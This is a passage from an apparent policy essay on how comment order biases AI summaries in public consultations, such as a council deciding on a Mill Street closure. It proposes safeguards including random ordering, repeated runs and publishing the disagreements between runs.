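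These results look more worrying than those of Zhu and colleagues, who found no consistent trend by position in summaries of public comments. The two findings are compatible, because their test could have missed a dip in the middle. Speeches are also longer than comments and are attributed to named speakers, so omissions are easier to detect.

Splitting the material doesn't always help. Cunningham and colleagues describe earlier research in which splitting improved summaries of scientific papers but worsened summaries of other kinds of text. They suggest dividing the material at meaningful boundaries, such as between speeches, rather than at arbitrary points. A consultation could do the same by having the model extract the main points of each comment before combining points from different comments.

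### Is this a fairness problem?

Enríquez and colleagues argue that everyone in a deliberation should have an equal opportunity to contribute and be heard. An order effect violates this principle for no good reason. A good argument may deserve more influence than a weak one, and a widely shared view may deserve more space, but a comment's position in a spreadsheet doesn't make it more important.

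A random order gives everyone the same chance of a good position, but it is much harder to defend than the lottery that chooses the members of a citizens' assembly. An assembly needs a lottery because it can't seat the whole population. The organisers of an AI-assisted deliberation could easily avoid one by running the summarising system again in a different order, and most participants don't know that the lottery is happening.

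The opposing view is that order distracts from bigger problems, and there is good evidence for part of this. Zhu and colleagues found that models represented minority views less well than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that non-English speakers and parties outside the left of centre fared worse, and that these gaps persisted after the change of method reduced the effect of speaking order. The choice of task matters too. Hafid and colleagues warn that selecting opinions for consensus can erase minority voices, which shuffling the opinions would not reveal.

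Order effects can make the neglect of minority views worse. Suppose a model overlooks everything in the middle half of a randomly ordered list of 1,000 comments. A view that 300 people express will almost certainly also appear outside the middle half. But the model has a one-in-eight chance of missing a view that only three people express, and a one-in-two chance of missing a view that only one person expresses. An order effect can therefore remove a rare view altogether while hardly changing how well the average comment is represented.

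Letting participants object may help with both problems. In the Habermas Machine experiments, minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After participants wrote critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. A resident whose point is missing can say so, whatever caused the omission. This is much harder with 5,000 people than with five, because somebody or something has to summarise the critiques, and their order may affect that summary too.

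People also show order effects, so human rapporteurs and chairs are not fully neutral either. A tired official may give the 900th comment less attention than the first. It is fairer to compare a model with the person who would otherwise do the work than with a perfect summariser.

Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators, and participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. But the mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for good statements, not professionals. Outside raters found no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority view. The experiment wasn't designed to test how either kind would change if the opinions came in a different order.

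No one seems to have directly compared how argument order affects people and models. Researchers could ask 60 professional rapporteurs to summarise the same 40 comments, with 20 rapporteurs reading them in each of three orders, and have a model summarise each order 20 times. Until someone does this, we can only guess whether order affects models more than people.

Even if order turned out to affect models and rapporteurs equally, there would be two reasons to hold models to a higher standard. First, if hundreds of councils use the same model, the same bias may recur in all their reports, whereas different rapporteurs may lean in different directions. Second, a council can rerun a model with the comments in a new order, but a rapporteur can't forget the comments and start over.

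### When a small effect decides the outcome

Even when the average effect of order is close to zero, order can change the result for a council that runs a system once on a close question. Suppose a model rates the Mill Street closure from 0 to 100, and the council treats anything above 50 as support. The average rating over all orders is 52, and ratings vary between orders with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, as in the earlier example. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about a third of the orders will produce a rating below 50. From a single run, the council can't tell whether its rating is on the same side of 50 as the average.

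The danger is greater if someone can choose the order. An official who opposes the closure could try ten random orders and publish the one with the lowest rating. The chance that at least one rating falls below 50 is 98%. Even with a true average of 56, the chance is still about 64%. Each report would be a genuine output of the system, so an auditor who looked only at the published version would find nothing wrong.

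The text may then influence the people it describes. In the Habermas Machine experiments, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion but didn't rise when people only read and rated each other's opinions. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which people moved. So there is no evidence yet that a slant caused by order would spread to participants, but the possibility is a reason to check the text for slant before showing it to them.

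### What a public body could require

These checks would detect different problems, so a public body would need several of them.

| Requirement | What it would prevent or reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random order, drawn publicly after submissions close | Advantages for early or organised submitters, and officials choosing the order | Any effect of the order drawn |
| Several runs, each in a new order | Conclusions and themes that change between runs | Views that every run leaves out, and any slant from the prompt |
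| Repeat runs in the same order | How much changes through chance alone | Errors that recur in every run |
| Publication of all runs and their disagreements | Close decisions and selective reporting | Changes in emphasis, unless someone compares the texts |
| Links from each claim to its source comments | Invented or distorted claims | Comments that no claim uses |
| Links from each comment to the claims that use it | Comments that the report leaves out | Whether a comment received due weight |

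Sensemaker already provides some of this. Its sections on common ground and disagreement link to the statements behind them, along with their vote counts. Readers can use these links to check what the report includes, but every link could be correct in a report that omits wheelchair access. A list of the comments that no claim uses would reveal the omission. The list would be long for a big consultation, so staff could start with a random sample and with comments from the groups the decision affects most.

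Jigsaw's tools also include a program that summarises the same data several times and puts the results in one file. As described, it tests consistency between runs. Shuffling the comments before each run would also test the effect of order, provided the software keeps the comments in the order it receives them.

Repeating the analysis costs little. In April 2025, Jigsaw put the price of a full analysis of about 1,000 statements at under $1, so 20 runs would have cost less than $20. The main burden is reading 20 reports. The council can reduce it by deciding in advance what to compare, such as the recommendation, the five main themes and whether the report mentions access for disabled people. It should also interpret agreement cautiously, because even if ten runs in ten random orders all produce reports that support the closure, as many as a quarter of all possible orders could still produce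 reports that oppose it.

Publishing the disagreements would also correct a false impression of objectivity. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* describes a letter in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may trust an AI mediator because they misunderstand design choices such as how it ranks statements. Reporting that 14 of 20 runs supported the closure would show readers that the answer depends partly on the procedure.

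How much this matters depends on how the council uses the report. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that such texts should be used to suggest directions for discussion, not to make binding decisions. If the runs produce different conclusions about Mill Street, the sensible response is to find out which comments account for the difference and have councillors read those in full before they vote.
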